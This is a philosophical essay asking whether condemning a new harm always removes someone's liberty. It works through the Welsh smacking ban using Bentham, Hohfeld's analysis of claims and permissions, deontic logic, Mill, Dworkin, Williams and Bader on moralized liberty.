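# Whether every new moral prohibition takes away someone's liberty

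## The claim that protecting more means permitting less

Until 21 March 2022, a parent in Wales charged with assault for smacking a child could plead reasonable punishment, a common law defence about 160 years old. The defence ended when the main section of the National Assembly for Wales' *Children (Abolition of Defence of Reasonable Punishment) (Wales) Act 2020* came into force. The Welsh Government said in *Cosbi plant yn gorfforol nawr yn anghyfreithlon yng Nghymru* (2022) that children now had the same protection from assault as adults, and it counted Wales among more than 60 nations that had ended physical punishment. The Christian Institute objected that parents could no longer tap a toddler on the behind without fear of prosecution.

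Both descriptions are accurate, because the Act protected the child by taking a permission away from the parent. According to Law Wales' page on the Act, carers and anyone else acting in a parent's place lost it too, and the ban applies to visitors to Wales as well as residents.

When a society condemns a harm it used to allow, the reform usually protects some people by restricting what others may do. Some people draw a much broader conclusion from this, that widening moral concern always narrows liberty. Since liberty is itself one of the things morality protects, they argue, the principle that moral concern may expand but never contract is ill-defined or contradicts itself. This is an objection to a popular way of thinking about moral progress.

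### The expanding circle

The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), credits the phrase "the expanding circle" to the historian William Lecky, whose history of European morals appeared in 1869. Lecky described how moral concern at first covers only the family, then expands to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all of humanity, and finally influences how people treat animals. He wanted to explain how, if human beings share a moral sense, decent Romans could have enjoyed gladiatorial shows and civilised nations could have practised infanticide without remorse. He answered that standards differ from age to age, but the direction of improvement stays the same.

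Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on animals, turned the history into an argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He begins with a person who has to justify her conduct to the rest of her group. She cannot just say that it benefits her, since everyone else could say the same of theirs. She has to give her own interests no more weight than the similar interests of the others. Once she accepts this inside the group, she can ask why the interests of her society should count for more than those of another. She cannot answer "Because it is mine", since she has already given up that answer. The same reasoning leads her to include all human beings, and then every creature that can feel pleasure or pain, which Singer calls the "only justifiable stopping place".

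He does not conclude that people must treat a human and a mouse alike. Humans have interests in ideas, education and their future plans that mice lack. Where their interests are similar, as in avoiding pain, he gives them equal weight. He would stop the expansion at sentience, because a tree or a mountain has no interests to consider, and including it would change nothing.

Lecky's history and Singer's reasoning together suggest an *expand-only rule*, also called a one-way ratchet, under which moral concern should be extended and never withdrawn. If past exclusions look like prejudice in hindsight, a society might sensibly adopt such a rule to prevent new ones. The rule has several formal versions, which differ over what exactly may not shrink. Singer's reasoning supports a weaker claim, that moral concern should expand up to a certain point. It doesn't rule out correcting an inclusion that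 turns out to be a mistake.

Some criticisms of the expanding moral circle have little to do with liberty. The essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, doubts that the circle has only grown, since some groups have lost moral consideration while others gained it. Sauer accepts much of the growth but thinks that shrinking the circle is often right too. The Weimar constitution abolished aristocratic privileges in 1919, and hardly anyone now wants to restore the nobility's elevated status or go back to putting pigs on trial. If these critics are right, an expand-only rule gets history wrong or forbids some good changes. A defender could accept that, perhaps by making exceptions. The argument from liberty is more ambitious because it purports to show that every expansion contains a contraction, so no list of exceptions would save the rule.

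### Standing, weight, claims and permissions

Much depends on what expands and what contracts, and everyday words like "concern" and "liberty" blur it.

A being has *moral standing* if it counts morally for its own sake, so that its interests give others reasons for action. Unlike a pebble, a newborn baby has moral standing. The *moral weight* of a being with standing is how much its interests count against those of others. Two people can agree that a hen's pain matters and still disagree about how much extra a farmer should spend to prevent it.

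The philosopher Rafael Ruiz, in *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), complains that talk of a circle conflates standing with weight. He pictures standing as the circle's width and weight as its depth. Singer's view is then a cylinder, because comparable interests get the same weight for everyone inside. A hierarchical view, such as the one Shelly Kagan defends, is a cone, in which weight falls with distance from the centre. The cylinder and the cone may contain exactly the same beings. Ruiz adds that societies rarely treated women as having no standing at all, like rocks, so much of what people call inclusion was really an increase in weight. The Welsh ban looks like another such increase. The old defence covered only *reasonable* punishment, so the law already recognised that a child's pain counted for something.

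A *claim* is what one party has against another when the other owes it a duty. If Ann lends Ben ten pounds, Ann has a claim against Ben that he repay her. A *permission* is the absence of a duty not to do an act. Ben may whistle on his way home, because he owes nobody his silence. (The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld called this a privilege, and later writers call it a liberty.)

*Freedom from interference*, or negative freedom, is different again. A person has it when others do not prevent her from acting, whether or not the act is right. A burglar who finds the house empty is free in this sense to take the silver, though he has no permission to. A walker who has permission to use a public footpath lacks this freedom if a farmer has padlocked the gate.

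The Welsh reform immediately ended parents' legal permission to smack their children, but how much freedom from interference they lost depends on what police officers and social workers do. Nobody interferes with a smack that nobody sees or reports. The Christian Institute was worried about interference when it cited official advice that parents could face charges of common assault. Someone who says that the ban "took away a liberty" might mean either loss.

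### Bentham on what rights cost

The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham stated the trade between protection and liberty most bluntly, in *Principles of the Civil Code* (published in English in 1843, in a version his editor John Bowring based on an earlier French edition and the original manuscripts). Bentham argues that rights benefit those who hold them, that obligations burden those who must fulfil them, and that the law cannot create one without the other. A field is my property because everybody else is obliged to leave its produce alone, and an official has the right to command because the people of a district are obliged to obey. Each obligation turns some act that people could previously do without punishment into an offence, and Bentham even describes the establishment of rights as "the creation of offences".

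Bentham argues that even good laws take away liberty. He writes that it is impossible to protect person, life, reputation, property or even liberty itself except "at the expense of liberty". A law against kidnapping, for example, protects people's liberty by taking away the liberty to kidnap.

Bentham took this as a reason to demand a justification for each new right, not to stop creating rights. He held that restraint causes some pain, besides any inconveniences the particular restraint brings, so a legislator should impose a burden only to confer a benefit of greater value. Whoever proposes a coercive law must be ready to show that there is a specific reason for it, and that this reason outweighs the general reason against every law, which is that it restricts liberty. Philosophers would now call that general reason *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in every case but can be outweighed.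 A ban on smacking passes this test if the harm it spares children outweighs the burden it puts on parents. Bentham was generally optimistic about this balance, and thought that even under a bad government people gain far more than the liberty they give up is worth.

Bentham's opponents, whom he calls "zealots of liberty", defined liberty as the power to do whatever does not hurt another, a formula close to the one in the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. On that definition, a ban on hurting people takes no liberty from anyone. Bentham thought this a perversion of the language. People ordinarily say that fools and the wicked should lose their liberty because they abuse it, which would make no sense if liberty covered only harmless acts. The definition also implies that nobody could know whether he was at liberty to do something until he had traced all its consequences, and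 that an officer would have no liberty to punish a thief, since punishment hurts the thief.

The last example works against a definition of liberty in terms of *hurt*, but a more careful opponent could define liberty as the power to do whatever does not *wrong* another, and a just punishment does not wrong the thief. The point about ordinary usage is harder to answer.

Bentham was writing about statutes and courts, whereas the expanding circle concerns morality, most of which no court enforces. The American ecologist Aldo Leopold applied a similar idea to ethics. Leopold (1949) recalls that Odysseus, home from Troy, hanged a dozen slave-girls of his household on one rope, and that this raised no question of right or wrong because the girls were property. Since then, Leopold writes, ethics has spread to many more kinds of conduct, with "corresponding shrinkages" in the conduct that people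 judge by expediency alone. He defines an ethic, in ecological terms, as "a limitation on freedom of action in the struggle for existence". He approved of such limits and wanted ethics to spread further, to the land itself.

Sauer writes that all moral norms constrain, because the acts that morality permits are a subset of the acts that people can perform. But societies also drop prohibitions, a process he calls *demoralization*. People once thought it scandalous to buy life insurance, because it seemed to put a price on a human life, and most now consider it prudent. So moral progress as a whole need not shrink the set of permitted acts. The argument about liberty concerns only the part of moral progress that consists in condemning new harms.

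### The argument step by step

With the terms in place, the argument has four premises and two conclusions.

1. To condemn a new harm is to forbid an act that society used to permit.
2. To forbid an act is to withdraw a permission.
3. To withdraw a permission is to take away a liberty.
4. People's liberty is itself an object of moral concern.
5. So every expansion of moral concern is also a contraction of it.
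6. So nobody can follow a rule that moral concern may expand but never contract.

Bentham would have accepted something close to the first four steps, at least for law. He would have disagreed with the fifth, because he weighs the loss of liberty against what is gained, and a loss that brings a larger benefit does not obviously make concern any smaller. The fifth step follows from the fourth only if moral concern shrinks whenever something it protects suffers a loss, whatever anyone gains in return. On that assumption, the Welsh ban withdraws concern from parents.

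The sixth step also needs careful reading, because a society could obey an expand-only rule by never changing its morality. The argument is supposed to show that the rule allows expansion but forbids something that every expansion involves.

Philosophers can resist the argument at nearly every step. They can answer the first with expansions that forbid nothing new, as when a government starts to count foreigners' interests in deciding how to spend its aid budget. The second follows almost from the definition of a permission, but someone who thinks that smacking was always wrong will say that parents never had a *moral* permission to lose, only a legal or customary one. The third raises the dispute between Bentham and the zealots over whether freedom to do wrong is liberty at all. Few people reject the fourth outright, though many would limit it to liberties that matter, such as speech or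 control of one's own body, and deny that the liberty to hurt someone deserves any concern. Critics reply to the fifth that a parent who may no longer smack keeps her full standing and weight, and that the new protection may leave people freer on the whole. A defender of the rule can answer the sixth by saying that the rule was only ever meant to stop societies from withdrawing standing and does not cover permissions.

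## How a new duty cancels a permission

The second premise, that to forbid an act is to withdraw a permission, rests on definitions from Wesley Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Hohfeld complained that judges drew bad conclusions because they used the word "right" for several different relations. He sorted these relations by what each one implies about the other party (its *correlative*) and what it rules out for the same party (its *opposite*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, this is by far the most widely followed analysis of the form that rights take.

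Hohfeld treats claims and duties as correlatives, so "Ann has a claim against Ben that he stay off her land" is equivalent to "Ben owes Ann a duty to stay off." Permission and duty are opposites.

Hohfeld points out that a permission to do something conflicts only with a duty *not* to do it. Suppose Ann has contracted with Ben to go onto her own land. She then has both a permission and a duty to go, and the two are consistent.

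These two relations are enough for a proof. Let the act be opening Ann's letters.

1. Ann gains a claim against Ben that he not open her letters.
2. Claims and duties are correlatives, so Ben now has a duty to Ann not to open them.
3. A permission is the absence of a duty with the opposite content, so Ben has a permission, as regards Ann, to open her letters only if he has no duty to her not to.
4. He has that duty, so he no longer has that permission.

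"Ann has a claim" and "Ben has no permission" describe the same relation, so Ann's claim does not cause Ben to lose his permission. It also makes no difference why she gained the claim or whether she deserved it. Hohfeld makes this point about an English shipping case in which the judge, Lord Bowen, saw an apparent conflict between the plaintiffs' right to protection in their trade and the defendants' right to run their business as they liked. Hohfeld answers that the first right is a claim and the second a permission. They cannot conflict, because the plaintiffs have the claim exactly where the defendants lack the permission. A court that enlarges the claim therefore reduces the permission to the same extent.

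Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, has a matching rule. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*, trace it to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who observed in 1951 that permission stands to obligation as possibility stands to necessity. If O means "it is obligatory that" and P means "it is permissible that", the rule is

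P*p* ↔ ¬O¬*p*

or in words, an act is permissible if and only if there is no obligation not to do it. A ban on *p* is the obligation O¬*p*. Add that to a consistent code and P*p* becomes false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* distinguishes the permissible from the *optional*, meaning acts that a person may either do or not do. Smacking was optional for Welsh parents before 2022. The ban ended their permission to smack but not their permission to refrain. A duty to act instead removes the permission not to act, so parents who must have a child educated have lost the permission to leave her untaught.

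### What the proof leaves out

The logician's formula mentions no people, whereas Hohfeld's permissions always hold towards someone. In one of his examples, X owns a shrimp salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X then loses his permission towards Y to eat the salad but keeps it towards everyone else, because he has promised them nothing. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) uses Hohfeld's scheme to distinguish permission towards one person from permission in the aggregate. Whether X may eat the salad, with no particular person specified, is a question about aggregate permission, and a duty to one person is enough to make the answer no.

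Hohfeld also uses the salad to show that a permission to act does not include a claim that others let one act. Suppose its owners tell X that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't agree not to interfere. X now has a permission, so he wrongs nobody if he gets the salad. But if one of the owners holds the dish so tightly that X can't get any, X has no grounds for complaint. Hohfeld accuses another judge, Lord Lindley, of missing this. Lindley began with a man's liberty to earn his living, called it a right, and concluded that everyone else had a general duty not to prevent him. Hohfeld thought there might be good policy reasons for such a duty, but that it did not follow from the liberty alone.

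People can easily make the same mistake about reforms. When they say that Wales abolished a parent's *right* to smack, they may mean only that parents no longer have permission to do it, which the proof supports. If they mean that parents once had a claim against interference, they need separate evidence that the old law gave parents that claim.

### Counting the permissions

Ann, Ben and Cara share a house where, at first, anyone may open anyone's letters. If Ann alone gains a claim against each housemate that they leave her letters shut, she has two claims. Ben and Cara each lose one permission, the permission to open Ann's letters, but Ann may still open theirs.

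If Ann, Ben and Cara each gain such a claim against the other two, there are six claims, six duties and six lost permissions. Each housemate has gained two claims and lost two permissions. With *n* people, the number of each is *n*(*n* − 1), so in a town of a thousand, a rule of this kind creates 999,000 claims and cancels 999,000 permissions.

The losses are not always spread so evenly. Suppose the act is hitting, and Cara is replaced by a newborn baby, who can have claims but cannot owe duties. Ann and Ben each gain a claim against the other, and the baby gains one against each of them. Ann and Ben therefore lose two permissions each, while the baby loses none.

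These sums only count relations. Listing opening letters before noon and opening them after noon as separate acts turns six claims and six lost permissions into twelve of each. The two totals still match, but nobody in the house is worse off for the recount. So a legislator cannot tell whether the burden is large or small from the matching of rights and obligations that Bentham insisted on.

The sums also depend on every claim coming with a definite duty on a definite person. The legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Neil MacCormick both offered counterexamples to the view that claims and duties always come in pairs. Jonker (2017), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, defends the pairing by allowing claims and duties to be more or less abstract, so that either may be general, unspecified or indefinite. If a society agrees that every orphan has a claim to a home before it settles who must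 provide one, then on a view like Jonker's an equally indefinite duty can match the claim. Somebody will lose the permission to do nothing for orphans, though it is not yet settled who.

### Reforms that take no permission away

The first premise, that condemning a new harm forbids an act society used to permit, is weaker than the second. A government that starts to count foreigners in its aid budget is an imperfect exception, because its officials must now weigh foreigners' interests and are no longer permitted to ignore them. Other exceptions are clearer.

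Sometimes the act was already forbidden on other grounds. Suppose the law has always punished a stranger who kicks a farmer's dog, because the dog is the farmer's property, and people now come to think that the kick also wrongs the dog. The stranger acquires a second duty, but he had no aggregate permission to lose. The farmer did have an aggregate permission to kick his own dog, and he loses it. He could also previously release the stranger from the first duty by saying "Go ahead", but now that the dog has its own claim, the farmer's consent is no longer enough to permit the kick. So the exception covers people who were already under a duty that nobody was going to waive, which in practice is often most of the population.

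A reform may instead **remove a legal power**. A power, in Hohfeld's sense, is a person's ability to change legal relations by choosing to. For example, an owner can give away her watch, and two people can bind each other by a contract. Someone who lacks a power does nothing wrong by trying to use it, but the attempt has no legal effect. In many American cities, white homeowners used to sign covenants that barred the sale of their houses to Black buyers, and courts enforced them. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court ruled that state courts could not enforce these covenants. It accepted that owners could still sign them and keep to them voluntarily. The ruling removed much of the owners' power to bind one another but left them permitted to discriminate. Congress took away most of that permission in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

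The covenant ruling is a counterexample to the first premise, at least for the homeowners, though judges did acquire a new duty. A supporter of the argument could revise the premise to cover powers as well as permissions. She would then have to show that losing a court's help is a loss of liberty, which is harder to believe than the same claim about losing a permission.

Many people will object that the act was always wrong. If hitting a child wrongs the child now, it presumably did so in 1900, and the reformers only corrected parents' mistaken belief that they were morally permitted to do it. Hohfeld's scheme rules out a Victorian father having both a duty not to hit his child and a permission to do so, but it doesn't determine which he had.

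This is a strong reply to the argument as a claim about morality. It doesn't affect the legal version, because the father had a legal permission whatever the moral truth was, and Parliament or a court could end it on a particular date. The reply also doesn't cover acts that become wrong because circumstances change. Twelve villagers who empty their slops into a river may harm nobody, while a city that does the same may poison the next town. In that case the villagers' descendants have lost a real moral permission. Even where the act was always wrong, people lose something when they discover that it is. A father who sincerely and reasonably believed that he was doing his duty had an excuse, and his grandson, who knows better, does not. Anyone who gives this reply must also apply it to the prohibitions that societies drop. If buying life insurance was never wrong, the people who stopped condemning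 it gained no moral permission either. Whether a permission to do wrong would really be a liberty is a separate dispute, about moralized liberty.

Finally, a reform can lift a duty from one person while imposing a duty on another. Hohfeld notes that if X assaults Y, Y's ordinary duty not to use force against X lapses, and Y may use enough force to repel the attack. Suppose a society regards a husband's beating of his wife as lawful correction that she has a duty to bear. When it comes to regard the beating as assault, he loses the permission to hit her and she gains permission to fight him off. Similarly, abolishing slavery lifted the slave's legal duty to obey.

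The husband has still lost his permission, so this case is no exception to the second premise. But it shows that the premise does not imply that each new prohibition leaves a society with fewer permissions than before. Ann's household lost six permissions and gained none. The reform of marriage took one from the husband and gave one to the wife, and a reform that ended a whole system of obedience could create more permissions than it cancelled.

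### Permissions that somebody granted

So far we have treated a permission as the mere absence of a duty. Von Wright came to think that this covers two different situations. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), he points out that no lawgiver can list every possible act, because people keep inventing new ones. Nobody could get drunk on spirits before someone discovered distilling. The lawgiver may never have thought about a new act, which is then permissible only in the *weak* sense that no rule forbids it. An act is permissible in the *strong* sense if the authority has, roughly speaking, considered it and decided to allow it. Later writers also speak of explicit permission.

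Some weak permissions are worth very little. Von Wright remarks that if permission is only the absence of a ban, then everyone is permitted to do the things that nobody can do. A legislature that bans human cloning before any scientist can do it cancels such a permission, but no one has to change their plans.

An explicit permission can protect people more than the mere absence of a ban, and von Wright ranks such permissions by strength. At the weakest level, an authority tolerates an act by declaring that it will not interfere. It may also forbid others to hinder the person who does it. A still stronger permission orders others to make the act possible, as when a constitution grants a "right to work" and obliges employers to find jobs. Von Wright considers the idea that even toleration is a kind of promise. If so, an authority breaks its word when it bans an act it had declared it would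 tolerate, but not when it bans one it had never considered.

The Welsh defence of reasonable punishment looks like an explicit permission, since courts had long recognised it as an exception to the law of assault. That fits the view of the Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio, whom Hansen and van der Torre quote, that permissive rules exist to repeal a prohibition or limit its reach. The Danish jurist Alf Ross took a firmer line. In a passage that Atienza and Ruiz Manero quote, he says he has never heard of a law passed to declare some new kind of behaviour, such as listening to the radio, permitted. Lawmakers who see no reason to interfere keep quiet. On this view, the Welsh assembly only had to delete an exception to an old offence, without creating a new one.

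The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave explicit permissions a larger role. Kristan (2014), in *V bran izraznemu pojmovanju pravil* (a defence of the view that rules are acts of commanding), sets out the system they published in 1981. In this system, the commands of a king called Rex go on one list and his explicit permissions go on another. Rex announces "I hereby permit you to smoke." If he has never banned smoking, the list of commands does not change. But if he bans smoking the following year, the ban is on one list and the permission on the other, and his subjects face a conflict of norms. To resolve it, someone has to apply a rule of priority and strike out one of the two.

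If Rex had never mentioned smoking, the ban alone would have ended the weak permission, but removing an explicit permission takes a further step. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen came to a similar view late in life. According to Carpentier's *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*, Kelsen decided that the principle of non-contradiction does not apply to norms, so two valid norms can conflict without any logical impossibility. On this view, a later law defeats an earlier one only because the legal system contains a rule to that effect.

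Sometimes the permission prevails over the new ban. Bulygin imagined that King Rex appoints a Minister who can make laws but cannot alter the king's. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays. The Minister then bans hunting all week, but the ban has no effect on Saturdays. Bulygin also argues, against people like Ross, that it makes sense to permit an act that nobody has banned, because the permission prevents lower authorities from banning it. Constitutional guarantees of free speech or worship work this way, so a parliament's ban on a newly condemned harm may not cancel any permission.

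Until someone settles such a conflict, a person seems to have both a duty not to do the act and a permission to do it, which Hohfeld's scheme excludes. The legal scholar Michael Green, writing in Jotwell in 2025, thinks this can happen in real legal systems. He imagines that Texas requires a woman who has an abortion to compensate the estate of the fetus, while California leaves her at liberty not to compensate it. He argues that, under current views of the states' powers, both laws could apply to a Texan who has an abortion in California. Green uses the case against the philosophers Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore, who hold that a liberty is only the absence of a duty. If they are right, she cannot have both the duty and the contrary liberty, so one of the two states must be wrong about her legal position.

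So the proof about Ann and Ben holds within a single, consistent set of rules. It applies directly to most moral permissions, which are weak because people never thought of the act as wrong. But some moral traditions contain explicit permissions. In Genesis, God tells Noah that every moving thing that lives shall be food for him. Someone with no scripture only has to change her mind about eating meat, but a believer who comes to condemn it also has to reinterpret that verse, or find one that overrides it, before she can say that the permission has gone.

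### Conscience, opinion and law

"Forbid" has so far meant several things, from a change of mind to an Act of Parliament. John Stuart Mill distinguished them in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that to call an act wrong is to imply that a person ought to be punished for it by law, or failing that by other people's opinion, or failing that by his own conscience. A newly condemned harm is often punished first by conscience, then by opinion and finally by law, and the person who used to commit it loses something different at each stage.

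When people first come to believe that an act is wrong, those who do it lose a moral permission or, on the realist's account, the comfortable but mistaken belief that they had one. Their legal position doesn't change, and nobody stops them. A father in the 1970s who had read that smacking was cruel, and half believed it, could go on smacking, but no longer with a clear conscience.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill warned that social pressure can be worse than many kinds of political oppression. Its penalties are usually milder than the law's, but "it leaves fewer means of escape" and reaches further into the details of life. He thought that, for everyone except those rich enough not to depend on the goodwill of others, opinion could silence unpopular views as effectively as law, since a man might as well be in prison as be kept from earning a living.

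In Hohfeld's terms, neighbours who stop inviting the father to dinner are using permissions of their own, because they never owed him an invitation. They take no legal permission away from him, and he can still smack his child, though with worse social consequences. If they threaten him or bar his door, they interfere with him in the ordinary sense, and may well break the law themselves. Mill also tried to distinguish between kinds of milder pressure. He thought we may avoid a person whose habits we dislike, as long as we don't parade the avoidance, but should reserve moral blame for conduct that harms others.

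Society can properly condemn an act without prohibiting it by law. Mill held that some acts hurt other people, or show too little consideration for them, without violating their rights, and that the offender may then be "punished by opinion, though not by law". Breaking a confidence is often such an act. A new moral prohibition takes away a legal liberty only if society also decides to prohibit the act by law, which it may never do.

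When the law makes smacking a crime, the father loses his legal permission to smack and also a claim, which the proof about Ann and Ben leaves out. Before the ban, he had a claim against the police that they not arrest him for smacking. Afterwards, they may arrest him if they have proper grounds. The ban also exposes him to fines or prison, which his neighbours could not impose. But it gives him some protections that he never had against their disapproval: a court has to hear evidence, it can acquit him, and any sentence it passes comes to an end.

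## Whether losing permission to do wrong is a loss of liberty

Abraham Lincoln gave his *Address at Sanitary Fair in Baltimore* on 18 April 1864, during the American Civil War. Maryland had stayed in the Union as a slave state and was preparing the constitution that would abolish slavery there later that year. Lincoln said that the world had never had a good definition of liberty. He said some people used the word to mean that each man may do as he pleases with himself and the product of his own labour, while others meant that some men may do as they please with other men and the product of other men's labour.

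Lincoln illustrated the difference with a fable in which a shepherd drives a wolf from a sheep's throat. The sheep thanks the shepherd as its liberator, while the wolf denounces him for the same act as "the destroyer of liberty". Lincoln added that the sheep was a black one, and he thanked the people of Maryland for repudiating "the wolf's dictionary".

The third premise of the argument from liberty is that withdrawing a permission takes away a liberty. If that is true, the wolf was right that the shepherd took away its liberty, even if the shepherd was justified. One reply is that liberty covers only the acts a person has a right to do, so the wolf lost none. Philosophers call this *moralized liberty*. Opponents of this view say that liberty is freedom from interference, and that the shepherd took some of it from the wolf for an excellent reason.

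The premise could also be true by definition, since later writers use "liberty" as a name for Hohfeld's permissions. But that reading doesn't help the argument much, because the fourth premise is that people's liberty is an object of moral concern, and it's far from obvious that every permission is. The argument needs a kind of liberty that people lose when they lose a permission and that is also worth caring about.

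### Liberty and licence

John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), wrote that people living without a government would be in a state of liberty but not "a state of licence". They could do as they saw fit with themselves and their possessions, without anyone's permission, but only within the law of nature. Locke thought that anyone could discover this law by reasoning, and that it forbids people to harm one another in their life, health, liberty or possessions. It also forbids a man to destroy himself, or even a creature he owns, unless some "nobler use" than its mere preservation calls for it. On this view, a thief never had the liberty to steal, so stopping him doesn't take away any of his liberty.

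The philosopher Robert Nozick relied on a similar idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he attacked theories of justice that require wealth to fit a pattern, such as equality. Ralf Bader's *Liberty and justice* discusses Nozick's best-known example. Suppose everyone starts with equal wealth, and many people then pay to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. By the end of the season, he is far richer than anyone else. To keep wealth equal, the state would have to keep interfering with what people do with their own money. Nozick concluded that patterned justice conflicts with liberty, while his own theory, on which people are entitled to whatever they acquired or received justly, does not.

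Critics replied that property restricts liberty too. If Ann owns a field, the police may remove Ben from it, so Ben has less freedom from interference than he would if nobody owned it. Nozick could dismiss this objection only because he did not count walking on Ann's field as part of Ben's liberty. *Libertarianism, Freedom and the Problem of Circularity* (Łukasz Dominiak, 2018) quotes a passage in which Nozick says that other people's actions always limit our opportunities, but that whether they also make our choices involuntary depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did.

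David Owens (2026), in *Liberty, Equality, Authority*, also describes freedom in terms of rights. He holds that a person's freedom consists of her *prerogatives*, which are her permissions, the claims that protect them, and powers such as consenting and promising. Together they mark out a sphere that she is entitled to control. Owens contrasts this with *physical freedom*, the ability to act without interference. Suppose two neighbours disagree about their boundary, and a judge correctly rules for one and enforces the ruling. The loser then has less physical freedom, but the judge has violated none of the loser's prerogatives.

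This doesn't make Owens an opponent of the third premise, because he says that each person's prerogatives limit everyone else's freedom. If a child gains a new prerogative over her own body, the sphere her parents control shrinks. They then have less freedom in Owens's sense, although nobody wrongs them by enforcing the change. To refute the premise, a critic has to add Locke's claim that the wrong act was never inside the parents' sphere.

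Owens reserves the word "liberty" for the right to act on one's knowledge of what one owes to others. Neighbours who fall out over noisy parties have this right as long as the matter stays between them. Once a judge can rule on it, both must obey the ruling, even if one of them knows it is mistaken. Owens sees this as a reason to leave some disputes to people's consciences. It also means that a legal ban can take away liberty, in his sense, from people who never wanted to commit the harm, because a court now makes the final decision about what they owe. Moral condemnation alone does not take away this liberty.

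### Dworkin's test

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Do Values Conflict?* (2001) that the wolf's definition is wrong. He calls it the *flat* conception of liberty, meaning freedom to do whatever one might wish without interference from others, and attributes it to Mill and to Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas. By his account, both think that laws against theft are justified but insist that they compromise liberty.

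Dworkin prefers a *dynamic* conception, on which your liberty is your freedom to use the resources that a reasonably fair system of law has assigned to you as you wish, so long as you violate nobody's rights. A government restricts this liberty if it forbids you to spend your money on publishing criticism of it, or makes you wear a seatbelt in your own car, but not if it forbids you to steal.

Dworkin thinks that to decide which conception of liberty is better, we have to understand what is good about liberty, because it is a value. A dictionary or an opinion poll can't settle the question, and we can't investigate liberty as chemists investigate gold, whose nature doesn't depend on what people need or want. His test of a sound definition is that whenever someone's liberty is compromised by that definition, something bad has happened and something of value has been lost. He thinks nothing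 of value is lost when the law prevents him from knocking someone down and taking their wallet, or from kidnapping a child, so the flat conception fails.

Dworkin imagines an opponent, perhaps a follower of Nietzsche, who regrets anything that thwarts the natural impulses of the human spirit, even in a thief. He doubts that his audience believes this. He concedes that it may always be better, *pro tanto*, when people have what they want, but says the issue is whether anyone has been denied something he had a right to have.

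This test is narrower than the one Dworkin began with. At first, a loss of liberty had to involve the loss of something valuable, and now it has to involve a wrong. Bentham said only that a law against theft imposes a loss, not that it wrongs the thief, and Dworkin's concession leaves room for that. The narrower test is more damaging to someone who uses the argument from liberty, because she has to show more than Bentham did, and a small, regrettable loss to a thief hardly shows that society has stopped caring about him.

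The disagreement is also partly about words. Matthieu Queloz (2023), in *The Dworkin–Williams debate*, notes that Dworkin later used "freedom" to mean the ability to do what one wants, and "liberty" to mean the part of that freedom that a government would be wrong to constrain. In this usage, the thief loses freedom but no liberty, and Mill could accept the substance of that view while objecting to the terms.

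The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought the choice of words mattered. In a debate with Dworkin at a 1998 conference in New York on Berlin's legacy, he gave the example of a government that makes it practically impossible to run a private school, in order to give children more equal opportunities. A parent might accept that the government was acting rightfully and still resent the loss of liberty. On Dworkin's definition she would be confused, since a rightful restriction takes no liberty from her, but Williams thought her reaction was reasonable. He argued that in a society whose members disagree about equality, the losers need a way to say what a decision has taken from them, and the winners need a way to acknowledge it. He thought it was neither prudent nor respectful to tell the losers to revise their definitions.

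Even Williams did not count every restriction as a loss of liberty. Every political order has to stop people from murdering whomever they like, so nobody can accept such an order and also complain that it took away the liberty to murder. A Welsh parent's complaint about the smacking ban seems to survive this argument, because Wales evidently had a political order while the old defence was in force. A slaveholder is a harder case, because he accepted the state and relied on it to catch runaways. Williams could dismiss the slaveholder's complaint by saying that a legitimate order cannot include slavery, but that is already a moral judgment about slaveholding.

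Williams's argument also fits laws better than moral beliefs. He observed that a political decision doesn't imply that the losing side was wrong. But a society that comes to condemn smacking does judge that the parents who did it were wrong. It can't treat the change as only a political defeat for them, though it can acknowledge that they have lost something.

### Free, unfree and not-free

Bader's account of moralized liberty is more exact than Locke's or Dworkin's. Bader first considers whether a person has permission, in Hohfeld's sense, to do an act and, if she does, whether an obstacle prevents her in a way that violates her rights.

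| Her position | Does she have permission? | Does a rights-violating obstacle prevent her? |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | No |
| Unfree | Yes | Yes |
| Not-free | No | Makes no difference |

A walker is free to use a public footpath. If a farmer violates her right of way by padlocking the gate, he makes her unfree to use it. She is not-free to walk through his kitchen, and he takes no liberty from her by locking the kitchen door.

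On this account, an obstacle can make an act impossible without making anyone unfree to do it. Hohfeld's X had permission to eat the shrimp salad but no claim that its owners let him, so when one of them held on to the dish, X was still free to eat the salad but unable to. An obstacle can also make someone unfree to do what he already could not do. Bader imagines a man who cannot walk and whose neighbour wrongly builds an obstacle on his land. The neighbour makes him unfree to walk there because unfreedom depends on the violation of his rights, not on what he was able to do.

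How this affects the third premise depends on the kind of permission a reform removes. If hitting a child always wronged the child, parents were always not-free to do it, and a society that comes to condemn smacking takes away no liberty. But some acts become wrong. Villagers who emptied their slops into the river when it harmed nobody were free to do so, and their descendants in the city are not-free to do it. In a footnote, Bader distinguishes removing a permission from interfering with a liberty, and says that someone who loses a permission is no longer at liberty to do the act, as opposed to being unfree to do it. So nobody has infringed the city-dwellers' liberty, but they are free to do one thing fewer, and a supporter of the premise can fairly call that the loss of a liberty.

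It also matters whose rules determine what a person may do. If legal rules determine this, Welsh parents were free to smack their children on 20 March 2022 but not the next day, when a ban took effect, and every legal prohibition takes away a liberty, as the premise claims. Only a definition based on moral rights can avoid this result.

### The wolf's side of the argument

Berlin had his own version of the fable, which Queloz quotes: "total liberty for the wolves is death to the lambs". He agreed with Lincoln that the wolves should be stopped, but unlike Lincoln he was willing to call what they lost liberty. One advantage of calling it liberty is that people can agree on what a law prevents before they agree on whether the law is good.

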